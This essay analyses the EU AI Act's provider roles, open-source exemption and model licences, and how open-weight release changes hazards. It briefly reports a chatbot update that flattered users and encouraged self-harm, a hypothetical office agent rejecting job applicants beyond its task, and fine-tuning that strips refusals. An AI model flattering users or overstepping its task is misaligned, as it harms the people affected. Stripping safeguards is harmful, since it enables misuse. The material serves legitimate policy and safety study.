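The medical case has the latest date, although mistakes there can injure people. But medical device law already applies, and software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessor. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the corresponding duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treat this product route separately from Annex III. The duty to tell people that a system helps make decisions about them and the fundamental rights assessment apply only to Annex III systems. Article 26 therefore gives a job applicant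 a clearer right to know about the AI than it gives a patient, unless the medical application also falls under Annex III, as emergency triage does. Article 50 helps patients who talk to the application themselves, but not those whose doctor consults it.

The high-risk rules also exempt any system that a provider puts on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. Only the first unit has to be sold before that date, so Cedar could launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new customers. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so Dogwood would not have the Article 26 duties either. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, 2 August 2030.

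Cedar may be able to rely on this for longer if it has downloaded the model's weights, because it can then keep the old model for as long as it likes. If it uses Alder's API, Alder will eventually retire the model, and replacing it would probably be a significant design change.

### How a user becomes a provider

Roles can change after a product is on the market. Article 25 of the AI Act sets out three ways a deployer, distributor or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in Article 16.

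- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. If Dogwood offers Cedar's tool to its franchisees as "Dogwood Hire", Dogwood becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. The change must be one that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and it must affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Adding an analysis of video interviews to Cedar's tool would probably qualify. Adjusting a setting that Cedar had tested and documented would not.
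- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

A company could easily do the last of these by accident. Suppose Dogwood's personnel department pays for Alder's ordinary chatbot and writes a page of instructions telling it to score CVs. Dogwood hasn't trained a model or written any code, but it has probably become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. From December 2027 it would need its own risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. The outcome is less clear if one manager pastes in a single CV and asks for an opinion, because that could count as either changing the system's purpose or merely misusing it.

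These rules are separate from those on modifying a model. The one-third rule depends on how much compute went into changing the model, while Article 25 depends on what happened to the system and its purpose, so the same change can matter under one and not the other. If Dogwood spent $5 on fine-tuning the model inside Cedar's tool, the compute used would be far below the one-third threshold, but the change could make the tool's scores less accurate for some groups of applicants. If Cedar had not planned for such a change, Dogwood could become the provider of the hiring system while having no duties for the model.

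The Commission has yet to say how large a change to a system must be to count as a substantial modification. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the think tank CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

### Getting information from the model's provider

A new provider under Article 25 may know little about the system it has become responsible for. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

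But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Most chatbot providers have an obvious reason to add such a sentence to their terms. Dogwood would then have all the provider duties for its CV scorer and no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to meet them. That seems fair if Dogwood ignored a clear warning, but it does little to protect the applicants, who depend on somebody testing the system properly.

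Dogwood might still have a claim under Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, system, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The opt-out applies only to the previous paragraph, so Dogwood could argue that Alder must still make such an agreement. Alder would answer that it never supplied its chatbot for a high-risk system, and the article does not settle which of them is right.

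Cedar is in a stronger position because it openly buys a model for a hiring tool. Alder already owes it basic documentation under Article 53, but Cedar needs more. To show that its tool works for applicants of different ages and backgrounds, Cedar has to know which weaknesses Alder has already found and be able to test the model itself. The Omnibus made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines, so a supplier that refuses to cooperate could be fined.

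Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt from the written-agreement requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their licence is open. The requirement is awkward for a developer that publishes weights and never learns who downloads them. The licence could perhaps serve as the agreement, but standard licences rarely commit the developer to technical help. Cedar would have to ask Alder for a separate contract or rely on its own tests.

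After the sale, Alder may improve the model behind its API in a way that changes how Cedar's tool ranks people. If the change was not foreseen in Cedar's conformity assessment, the tool may no longer be the one that Cedar assessed. On a literal reading of the Act, Alder might then become the tool's provider, as a third party that substantially modified a high-risk system. But an authority seems more likely to expect Cedar to control its supply chain, for example by contracting for a fixed version of the model and for notice before Alder withdraws it.

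Supervision is also split. The AI Office supervises Alder's model, and it generally supervises a system too if the same corporate group developed both the system and its model. A national authority supervises Cedar's tool and Dogwood's use of it. If applicants complain and the cause lies in the model, the national authority may need the AI Office's help to get the relevant information from Alder.

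### Agents in the chain of roles

AI agents are systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The Act does not define them. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that do outside assessments.

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) fits agents into the Act's existing roles. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model is a system provider, and the model's provider keeps its own duties. The system provider's duties depend less on the agent's technical design than on the field it works in, the actions it can take and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that ranks applicants and books interviews is high-risk. An agent that drafts sales emails and runs advertising campaigns is normally subject only to the Act's transparency duties,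 though data protection and other laws also apply.

They advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also warn that an agent can change its behaviour during use as it accumulates memory and adapts to feedback, making it hard to tell foreseen adaptation from a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace such changes.

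In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more doubtful that the roles work at all. They argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and a clean division of labour between companies. With agents, the model's provider may not know which tools the agent has, the system's provider may not know what the deployer has connected to it, and the deployer may understand neither the model nor the system. Each can meet its own duties while nobody is able to prevent a failure. They call this the "many hands" problem and do not think that duties to disclose information can solve it.

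The two papers disagree less than this suggests. An inventory works well if Cedar decides which tools its agent can use and blocks the rest, but badly if customers can add their own tools after the sale. The objection about many hands is strongest in the second case.

Suppose Dogwood buys a general office agent and connects the agent to the company's email and staff files. A store manager tells it to clear the inbox backlog, and the agent ranks forty job applications and rejects thirty. Article 25 makes a company a provider if it changes a system's purpose, but the manager did not mention hiring, and the agent's provider did not advertise it for hiring. An authority could blame Dogwood for giving the agent unrestricted access to applications. It could also decide that a product sold for "any office task" was intended for hiring from the start, making its provider responsible.

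The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems deal with part of this. According to Pinsent Masons, they cover systems in which several components jointly influence a decision. The draft would treat linked agents that together serve an intended high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the hiring process into small, harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. This would not apply if nobody intended the high-risk purpose.

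### Does the hazard follow the use?

The case for duties based on use is strong where a system affects identifiable people through a particular decision. Suppose Alder's model makes a serious mistake in 2% of its answers. In marketing, an employee rewrites a slogan, but in recruitment a qualified applicant misses out on a job, and in medicine a patient may take the wrong dose. A law based only on the model would treat these cases alike. The most useful precautions also differ. An employer can compare rejection rates between groups and let a recruiter overrule the score, while a hospital can have a pharmacist check each dose.

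The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider declares, but the hazard depends on how people use it. Patients can ask an ordinary chatbot the same question about a dose that they would ask a medical application. If the chatbot's provider has not presented it as medical, it is probably not high-risk, even if it gives more medical advice than any specialised product. Article 25 does not change this when a patient asks at home, because a private user is not a deployer.

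Misuse is also largely outside the lists. Using a chatbot to write malicious software, for example, is not among the uses in Annex III. Article 5 bans harmful manipulation and might cover some scams, but it has no general rule against helping with crime. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the Code of Practice requires extensive precautions from the providers of the most capable models.

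It makes sense to put the burden of preventing criminal misuse on a company that can build in safeguards, because criminals will not follow a deployer's duties. But the Act puts this burden only on providers of systemic-risk models, so if a criminal uses a less capable model, there may be no one in the chain with a duty to prevent the misuse.

Agents can also fail in uses that nobody would think to list as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did better at Anthropic but lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These are anecdotes about early agents and small sums, but running a shop would not be a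 high-risk use even if the agent controlled a supermarket chain's purchasing budget. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas.

The high-risk duties would not necessarily fit such failures either. The Act's criteria for a system include accuracy, consistency and robustness, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider poor measures of whether an agent will complete a long task reliably. The Act also requires human oversight, but companies often buy agents so that nobody has to watch each step.

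The number of people affected makes little difference to these duties. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, a bakery that screens 40 people a year will wrongly reject about one, and a chain that screens 200,000 will wrongly reject 4,000. Both have the same duties under Article 26. The chain may need more staff to carry them out, but it does not have to test the tool more thoroughly or report its error rate. Integrating a system into a very large online platform moves its supervision to the AI Office but does not make a low-risk use high-risk.

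### Companies that host someone else's open model

The roles fit worst when a company runs an open model for others. Suppose Alder publishes its model's weights and also sells access through an API, where it filters requests and suspends abusive customers. Ginkgo, a cloud company, downloads the weights and sells cheaper access to the same model without either safeguard.

Like a site that only stores models, Ginkgo is probably neither the model's provider nor a distributor. It does not seem to be a deployer either, because its customers use the model for their own purposes.

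Ginkgo would be a system provider if it offered the model through its own chat website. A bare API is harder to classify, but it handles inputs and outputs, which could be enough to make Ginkgo a system provider under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose. As a system provider, Ginkgo would have to mark generated content and take reasonable measures against the sexual images covered by the new ban. It would not have to replace Alder's filters that block help with cyberattacks. If Alder's model were in the systemic-risk tier, Alder would still have to assess the risks of the model's use, but it could not see or block what happens on Ginkgo's servers.

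Article 25(4) fits Ginkgo better, because it applies to any third party that supplies a model or service for a high-risk system, whether or not it developed the model. If Cedar ran its hiring tool on Ginkgo's servers, Ginkgo would have to agree in writing to give Cedar the information and technical help it needs. Ginkgo would have no comparable duty to monitor an anonymous customer who asks the same model for malicious code.

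## What the open-source exemption requires and what it lifts

Ginkgo can run Alder's model because Alder published the weights. Publishing them may also have reduced Alder's duties. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt the provider of a general-purpose model from three of the five basic duties if the model is free and open-source in the Act's sense and does not pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
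|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that integrate the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for providers from outside it | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

The two remaining duties both concern training data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, they remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or about how the provider complied with copyright law.

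The exemption does not limit the AI Office's powers to request information and test models, but it makes foreign providers harder to reach. If Elm, the developer in Singapore, releases an exempt model, it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but not a representative in the EU for the AI Office to contact.

A modified version of an exempt model is not automatically exempt. Suppose Birch modifies an exempt model enough to become a provider and sells access to the result without publishing the new weights. Birch would owe all the ordinary duties for its modification, although the original developer owes only two.

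### The exemptions for systems and tools

Article 2(12) separately exempts free and open-source AI systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, concludes that this leaves only minimal-risk systems, which have no duties to lift. That is nearly right, but such systems do come with the AI literacy duty. An open-source program that sorts holiday photographs is exempt. An open-source chatbot must still tell people that they are dealing with AI, and an open-source tool for screening job applicants must still meet the high-risk rules.

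Article 2(12) does not help someone who publishes only a model. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) finds that open-source licensing offers researchers who put their models on GitHub only partial relief for general-purpose models and none for those with systemic risk.

The open-source exception in Article 25(4) covers tools and components but not general-purpose models. If Cedar uses both Alder's model and a free logging tool that Alder publishes, Cedar needs a written agreement with Alder for the model but not for the tool. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded Article 25(4) but kept the exception, and did not amend Articles 2(12), 53(2) or 54(6).

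### What the licence has to allow

The exemption for models has three conditions, which concern the licence, monetisation and public information. Providers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and those who wrongly conclude that they do risk a fine for the duties they skipped.

The European Commission requires the licence to grant four rights: to access the model, use it, modify it and distribute it, with or without changes. If the licence withholds any of these, the provider does not qualify. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

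- The licence allows only research or non-commercial use.
- It forbids users to pass on the model or its components.
- It restricts use above a certain scale, for example by requiring a further licence from companies with many monthly users.
- It requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A qualifying licence may require users to credit the developer, and may also require them to distribute the model and its derivatives on the same or comparable terms, a condition known as copyleft. Copyleft is optional, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes, so a licence that lets Birch sell its modified version on proprietary terms also qualifies.

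The Guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use beyond attribution and copyleft. A later one accepts specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Together, the two paragraphs would probably allow a ban on using the model to develop biological weapons. A ban on any use the developer considers unethical would probably fail, because it has no objective criterion. Traditional open-source licences allow use for any purpose, so the Commission is more lenient about restrictions than they are.

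Alder may also verify who downloads the weights, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The Commission treats a demand for personal data like a price, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A check against a sanctions list might qualify for this exception, but a sign-up form that feeds a marketing database would not.

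### Free models from companies that make money

Under Recital 103, models that their providers sell or otherwise monetise do not qualify for the exemption. In April 2025, Osborne took this to mean that developers who monetise their open models lose the exemption. Many such developers sell API access to the same models, so a broad reading would exclude most of them.

The Guidelines, published three months later, are narrower. The European Commission considers a model monetised if:

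- the provider offers it free to academics but charges businesses;
- users must buy support or maintenance to get access or make the model work;
- the model is available only on the provider's own platform, and users have to pay or see paid advertisements there.

A provider can sell optional services or premium versions with extra features without losing the exemption. Alder can publish its weights under a free licence and sell API access to the same model, because nobody has to use the API. If it offered the model only through the API, it would not qualify for the exemption. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million.

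A company that charges nothing can still be acting commercially, and so have a provider's duties. For example, Alder might give away its weights to attract customers to its API. The exemption covers this kind of release.

### What has to be public

The provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. A model that Alder sends only to selected partners under a free licence does not qualify for the exemption, because its weights are not public.

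Many publishers may wrongly assume that they are exempt. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face for references to the Act. It found that 1,394 of more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), or 0.033%, mentioned the Act. The paper suggests that some publishers may be relying on the open-source exemption, and warns that publishing on Hugging Face is not enough to qualify. About a third of the model repositories had no card. An earlier study it cites found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. Some of the others may state their terms elsewhere, but a model with no licence fails the first condition, because copyright law does not by default let others copy and change a work.

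These figures do not measure how many providers break the law. Most of the repositories probably hold small models or light modifications, whose publishers have no duties as providers and so do not need the exemption.

### Five models and their licences

A model has open weights if people can download them, but whether it is free and open-source depends on what its licence lets people do with it. The five models below all have public weights. The last column shows only whether each model meets the licence condition. These results are inferences from the Guidelines, not decisions of the AI Office.

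| Model | Main licence terms | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | Standard MIT licence | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | MIT, but products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name | Probably |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | MIT, but companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue have no rights | No |
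| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate agreement for commercial use if their revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | No |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a further licence, which Meta can refuse | No |

DeepSeek's model is the simplest case. Forkast reports that DeepSeek released it on 31 July 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets users do almost anything as long as they keep the copyright notice.

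Willison (2026), a software developer who collects unusual model licences on his blog, quotes the terms for both Kimi models and for Devstral 2. Kimi K2.5's licence is the hardest to classify. The Commission allows licences to require credit, but not to restrict use according to a product's size. Moonshot's clause for large companies doesn't stop them from using the model or make them pay, so it looks more like a demand for credit. The AI Office could still object that "prominently display" goes further than ordinary attribution and that the clause applies only to large users.

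Mistral released Devstral 2 together with a smaller model, Devstral Small 2. The smaller model's standard Apache 2.0 licence qualifies for the open-source exemption. Devstral 2's licence has a revenue cap, so it does not qualify, even though a small company can download and use both models for free.

The clause in Kimi K3's licence affects hosting companies like Ginkgo, which would need Moonshot's agreement once its group's revenue passed $20 million. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight", not "open source". The licence may not matter for the exemption, however, because K3 could be in the systemic-risk tier. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token. If only those are counted, training passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model.

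Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 called the model open source, but its licence contained the user cap, according to veda.ng (2026), which is based on a check of several model families' official pages in August 2026. IntuitionLabs adds that the cap depends on a company's user numbers in the month before the model's release, so it affects only a few very large companies. The cap still disqualifies the licence, because the Commission requires that everyone have the right to use the model. Meta also does not license the multimodal Llama 4 models to individuals or companies based in the EU, which alone breaches the access condition. Because Llama 4 was released before August 2025, Meta would have until August 2027 to prepare the documentation.

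### How the Commission's test differs from other definitions

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. According to *MusGO* (2025), a paper on openness in music-generating models, the definition requires access to the source code and weights, and sufficient information about the training data. Some critics consider this too strict for models that are useful to the open-source community, while advocates of open data consider it too weak because developers can keep the data itself private.

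*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* warned in May 2025 that a strict reading of the Act's "free and open-source" would exclude most open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, and might discourage their release. It also warned that a loose reading that accepted any open weights might let capable and risky models escape scrutiny. The Commission has since taken a middle course. It is strict about the licence but does not require training code or data, so DeepSeek can qualify but Meta cannot.

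Open-source licences are also hard to apply to models because they were written for software. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out that weights are learned parameters, not source code, and that there is no agreement on whether standard licence terms can govern them. The Guidelines describe free and open-source licensing as a use of copyright, so it could matter whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, a copyleft clause might be unenforceable, but Alder's promise not to restrict use would still give users what the exemption requires. Osborne describes a licence called OpenMDW, which tries to solve the problem by covering a model's weights, data, software and documentation together. Nvidia has since used it for one of its Nemotron models, according to IntuitionLabs.

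### Does openness make a model transparent?

The case for the exemption in recitals 102 and 104 has three premises:

1. A model is highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public.
2. The provider of such a model does not need to prepare separate documentation.
3. Free and open-source models help research and economic growth.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best available test of the first premise. It scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what each discloses, from the sources of its training data to how people use its flagship model. Averaging the published scores gives 50 points for the five developers with open weights and 35 for the eight closed ones.

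Most of that difference comes from three companies that sell mainly to other businesses: IBM (95 points) and AI21 Labs (66), which publish their weights, and Writer (72), which does not. Without these three, open and closed developers each average about 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks. If so, the kind of customer may explain the scores better than the release mode.

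Scores by topic show more clearly what openness reveals. This table gives the average share of questions each group answered adequately, calculated from the index's results.

| Topic | IBM and AI21 Labs | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model information, such as size and architecture | 88% | 75% | 13% |
| Capabilities | 75% | 50% | 28% |
| Training compute | 61% | 26% | 17% |
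| How the developer acquired its data | 96% | 22% | 18% |
| Size and composition of the data | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Risks | 80% | 13% | 28% |
| Measures against those risks | 70% | 7% | 40% |

The exemption requires developers to disclose information about the model itself, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose much more of this than closed developers do. They disclose only slightly more about how they acquired their data, and less about risks and safeguards. The first premise therefore holds for a model's design but not for its training or testing.

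A qualifying licence does not seem to raise transparency scores much. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 have standard free licences and averaged 29 points, while Llama 4 scored 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, notes that Meta had scored 60 a year earlier and published no technical report for Llama 4. Part of the fall may reflect stricter questions. The sample is small and dates from 2025, before the Commission could impose fines.

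### Does transparency make the documentation redundant?

The second premise is more convincing for integrators than for authorities. If Cedar downloads an open model, it can run its own tests, keep a fixed version and read the published information on capabilities and limitations. This gives Cedar much of the information that the documentation for integrators would have contained, and Cedar can examine the model more closely than an API customer could.

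Much of the documentation for authorities contains information that nobody can get from the model's weights, and the public training summary provides only part of it. The AI Office can download an open model and test it without asking the provider. This partly makes up for the missing evaluation results but does not show how the provider trained the model.

Openness often helps companies that need to estimate a model's training compute for the one-third rule. Four of the five open developers in the index disclosed the size of their training data, compared with one of the eight closed ones. But the exemption does not require open developers to disclose that size or the training compute. AI21 Labs disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but did not disclose the figure in 2025.

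### Research and growth

The third premise is well supported for research. Qi and colleagues could study how fine-tuning weakens Llama 2's refusals on their own machines because Meta had published the weights. But Llama 2 would have failed the Commission's licence test because it had a 700-million-user cap. Much academic work only requires that researchers can download and change a model.

Companies have more use for a free licence. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that Apache 2.0 became close to the default licence for Chinese open models after DeepSeek released R1. It argues that familiar, permissive terms made it much easier for companies to use these models in real products, and that custom licences made it harder. Hugging Face hosts open models and benefits from their spread, but the argument is plausible because a company's lawyers don't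 have to review a standard licence again for every model.

The exemption does not necessarily lead to more open models. It spares the provider from preparing two sets of documents and paying for a representative, but these savings are small compared with the cost of training a large model. They may matter more to a small developer. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice in which the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, said it had retired two older versions partly to prepare for the Act's requirements. This single case does not show whether lighter paperwork would have changed the decision.

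### The dispute over open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company claims the benefits of open source while sharing little. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) treats the exemption as a bargain: a company escapes some duties in return for contributing something of value to Europe's AI ecosystem. A company can break that bargain by withholding parts of the technology or its documentation, or by limiting access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. The paper also cites a complaint that the Act never properly defines a free and open-source licence.

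The Guidelines, published a month later, addressed much of this. They exclude restrictive licences and treat sign-up forms that collect personal data for commercial purposes as a form of payment. A company can still qualify while keeping its training code and data private, so the complaint about withheld technology remains. The Guidelines are also not binding, so a company whose licence has a user cap could argue in court that the licence meets the Act's own wording. Recital 102 would make that argument difficult, since it refers to users who can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model.

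Open-source groups have reason to want a strict test, because a loose one would let companies with restrictive licences claim the same status as open projects. Osborne welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques" and urges them to check their licences. He and the critics agree that the open-source label alone should not be enough to qualify. The main remaining disagreement, including within the open-source movement, is over training data.

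### Why the relief stops at systemic risk

Under Recital 104, the provider of a systemic-risk model is not excused from its duties just because the model is transparent and has an open-source licence. The argument for the exemption is that public weights can replace some documents about a model, which does not extend to a risk assessment the provider has not carried out or measures it has not taken.

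Because of this limit, a provider's duties increase abruptly at the threshold. If Alder releases its model of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP under Apache 2.0, it must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. If private synthetic data brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, Alder must meet all the ordinary duties and the four in Article 55, unless it successfully contests the classification. The ordinary duties include preparing the documentation from which it would otherwise be exempt, even though its weights are just as public.

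Nothing in recitals 102 to 104 states that open models are safer than closed ones. Open release can increase some hazards, because the developer loses control over who uses the model and which safeguards remain. The exemption does not remove any duty to add safeguards, since providers of models below the systemic-risk tier have no such duty. It can reduce safety less directly, because exempt providers do not have to document their evaluation results. If a small distilled model has unusual abilities, the AI Office might learn of them from the provider's evaluation results, but it has to ask for those results specifically or download the model and test it.

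## How open release changes the hazard

Suppose Alder sells access to its model through an API in January and publishes the weights in June. The model's capabilities don't change, and on the Commission's reading it stays in the same tier. But Alder loses most of its control over who uses the model and how, and anyone can now inspect the model, change it and run it privately.

| | Hosted access | Open weights |
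|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Users can try to get round refusals and filters but cannot switch them off | Users can leave out the filters and train away the refusals |
| Misuse | Alder can monitor requests and close accounts | Alder sees nothing unless a hosting company helps |
| Faults found later | Alder can correct the model for everyone at once | Alder can publish a better version, but old copies keep the fault |
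| Withdrawal | Alder can switch the model off | Alder can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still work |
| Outside study | Researchers see what the API shows them | Researchers can examine and alter the model itself |
| Private data | Users send their data to Alder or its cloud company | Users can keep their data on their own machines |

### What the developer can no longer do

Open release weakens both refusals, which are part of a model's trained behaviour, and filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A November 2026 report from the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts the cost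 of doing this to a leading open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work more expensive.

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past refusals, and several of the attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used closed developers' own fine-tuning services. But the developer of a hosted model, unlike one who has released the weights, can respond by improving the filter or closing the account.

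Monitoring helps less with some kinds of misuse than with others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a request to find flaws in a piece of software could come from a thief or from the company that wrote it. Alder would see the request but might not know which of them sent it. Open release does not always end monitoring. Hosting companies like Ginkgo know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some checks with them, but nobody can check a copy on a private server.

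Closed and open models differ most clearly in how their developers can correct faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, which has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. If someone finds a similar fault in that model, OpenAI can only publish a correction and hope that people install it.

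### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated before releasing the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. For biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether releasing the larger model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

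For the test described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of the larger model that answered harmful requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

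The model stopped refusing almost completely and kept its general abilities. In biology, the modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open model R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High".

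The hacking results were even weaker. Training on 264 practice challenges raised the score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field, and the company published the weights.

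Wallace and colleagues tested the model an attacker would end up with, which is the study's great strength. Developers of open models had often reported only the released version's refusal rate, which is of little use if refusals are easy to remove. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because the researchers did not give those models the same treatment and so probably underestimated them.

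The comparison with closed models was less cautious. To represent what an attacker could get from a hosted model, the biology tests used a version of o3 with its refusals removed. This assumes the attacker can get round all of o3's safeguards. If the safeguards stop even some attackers, the scores understate the danger that open release adds. Wallace and colleagues also used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and they did not try putting back the biological texts that OpenAI had left out of the original training. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it ran some of the tests with SecureBio.

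The hacking result is also dated. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These general weaknesses also make agents worse at ordinary jobs, so developers have since worked hard on them. A developer that used the 2025 findings to justify releasing a 2026 model would be relying on limits that may no longer exist.

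### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove safeguards after release, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Training each one takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, well below the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model.

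The team trained one model on the full data. For others, it first removed documents that might teach facts useful for biological weapons. A quick search for suspicious terms flagged less than 10% of the documents. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder one used a small classifier to check some of them and restore the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

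The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance in one format. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards in a few hundred steps if those safeguards were added after the main training. Harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken trained refusals, did not restore the missing knowledge.

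The attack was small compared with what OpenAI's hypothetical adversary could mount. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. An attacker with a million dollars could do far more, though a larger model would also cost more to retrain. The questions tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through a real attack.

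Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Another defence, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. They note that someone who already has the right document may gain little from the model. That is true if the person only needs to look up a fact, but it is less clear if they need to plan an experiment from twenty documents.

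OpenAI had less success with filtering. It reused an existing filter for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did no worse in biology than a comparable closed model trained without the halving. Most likely, the remaining half of each dataset still contained most of its facts. Casper and colleagues say that the details of the method may matter, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

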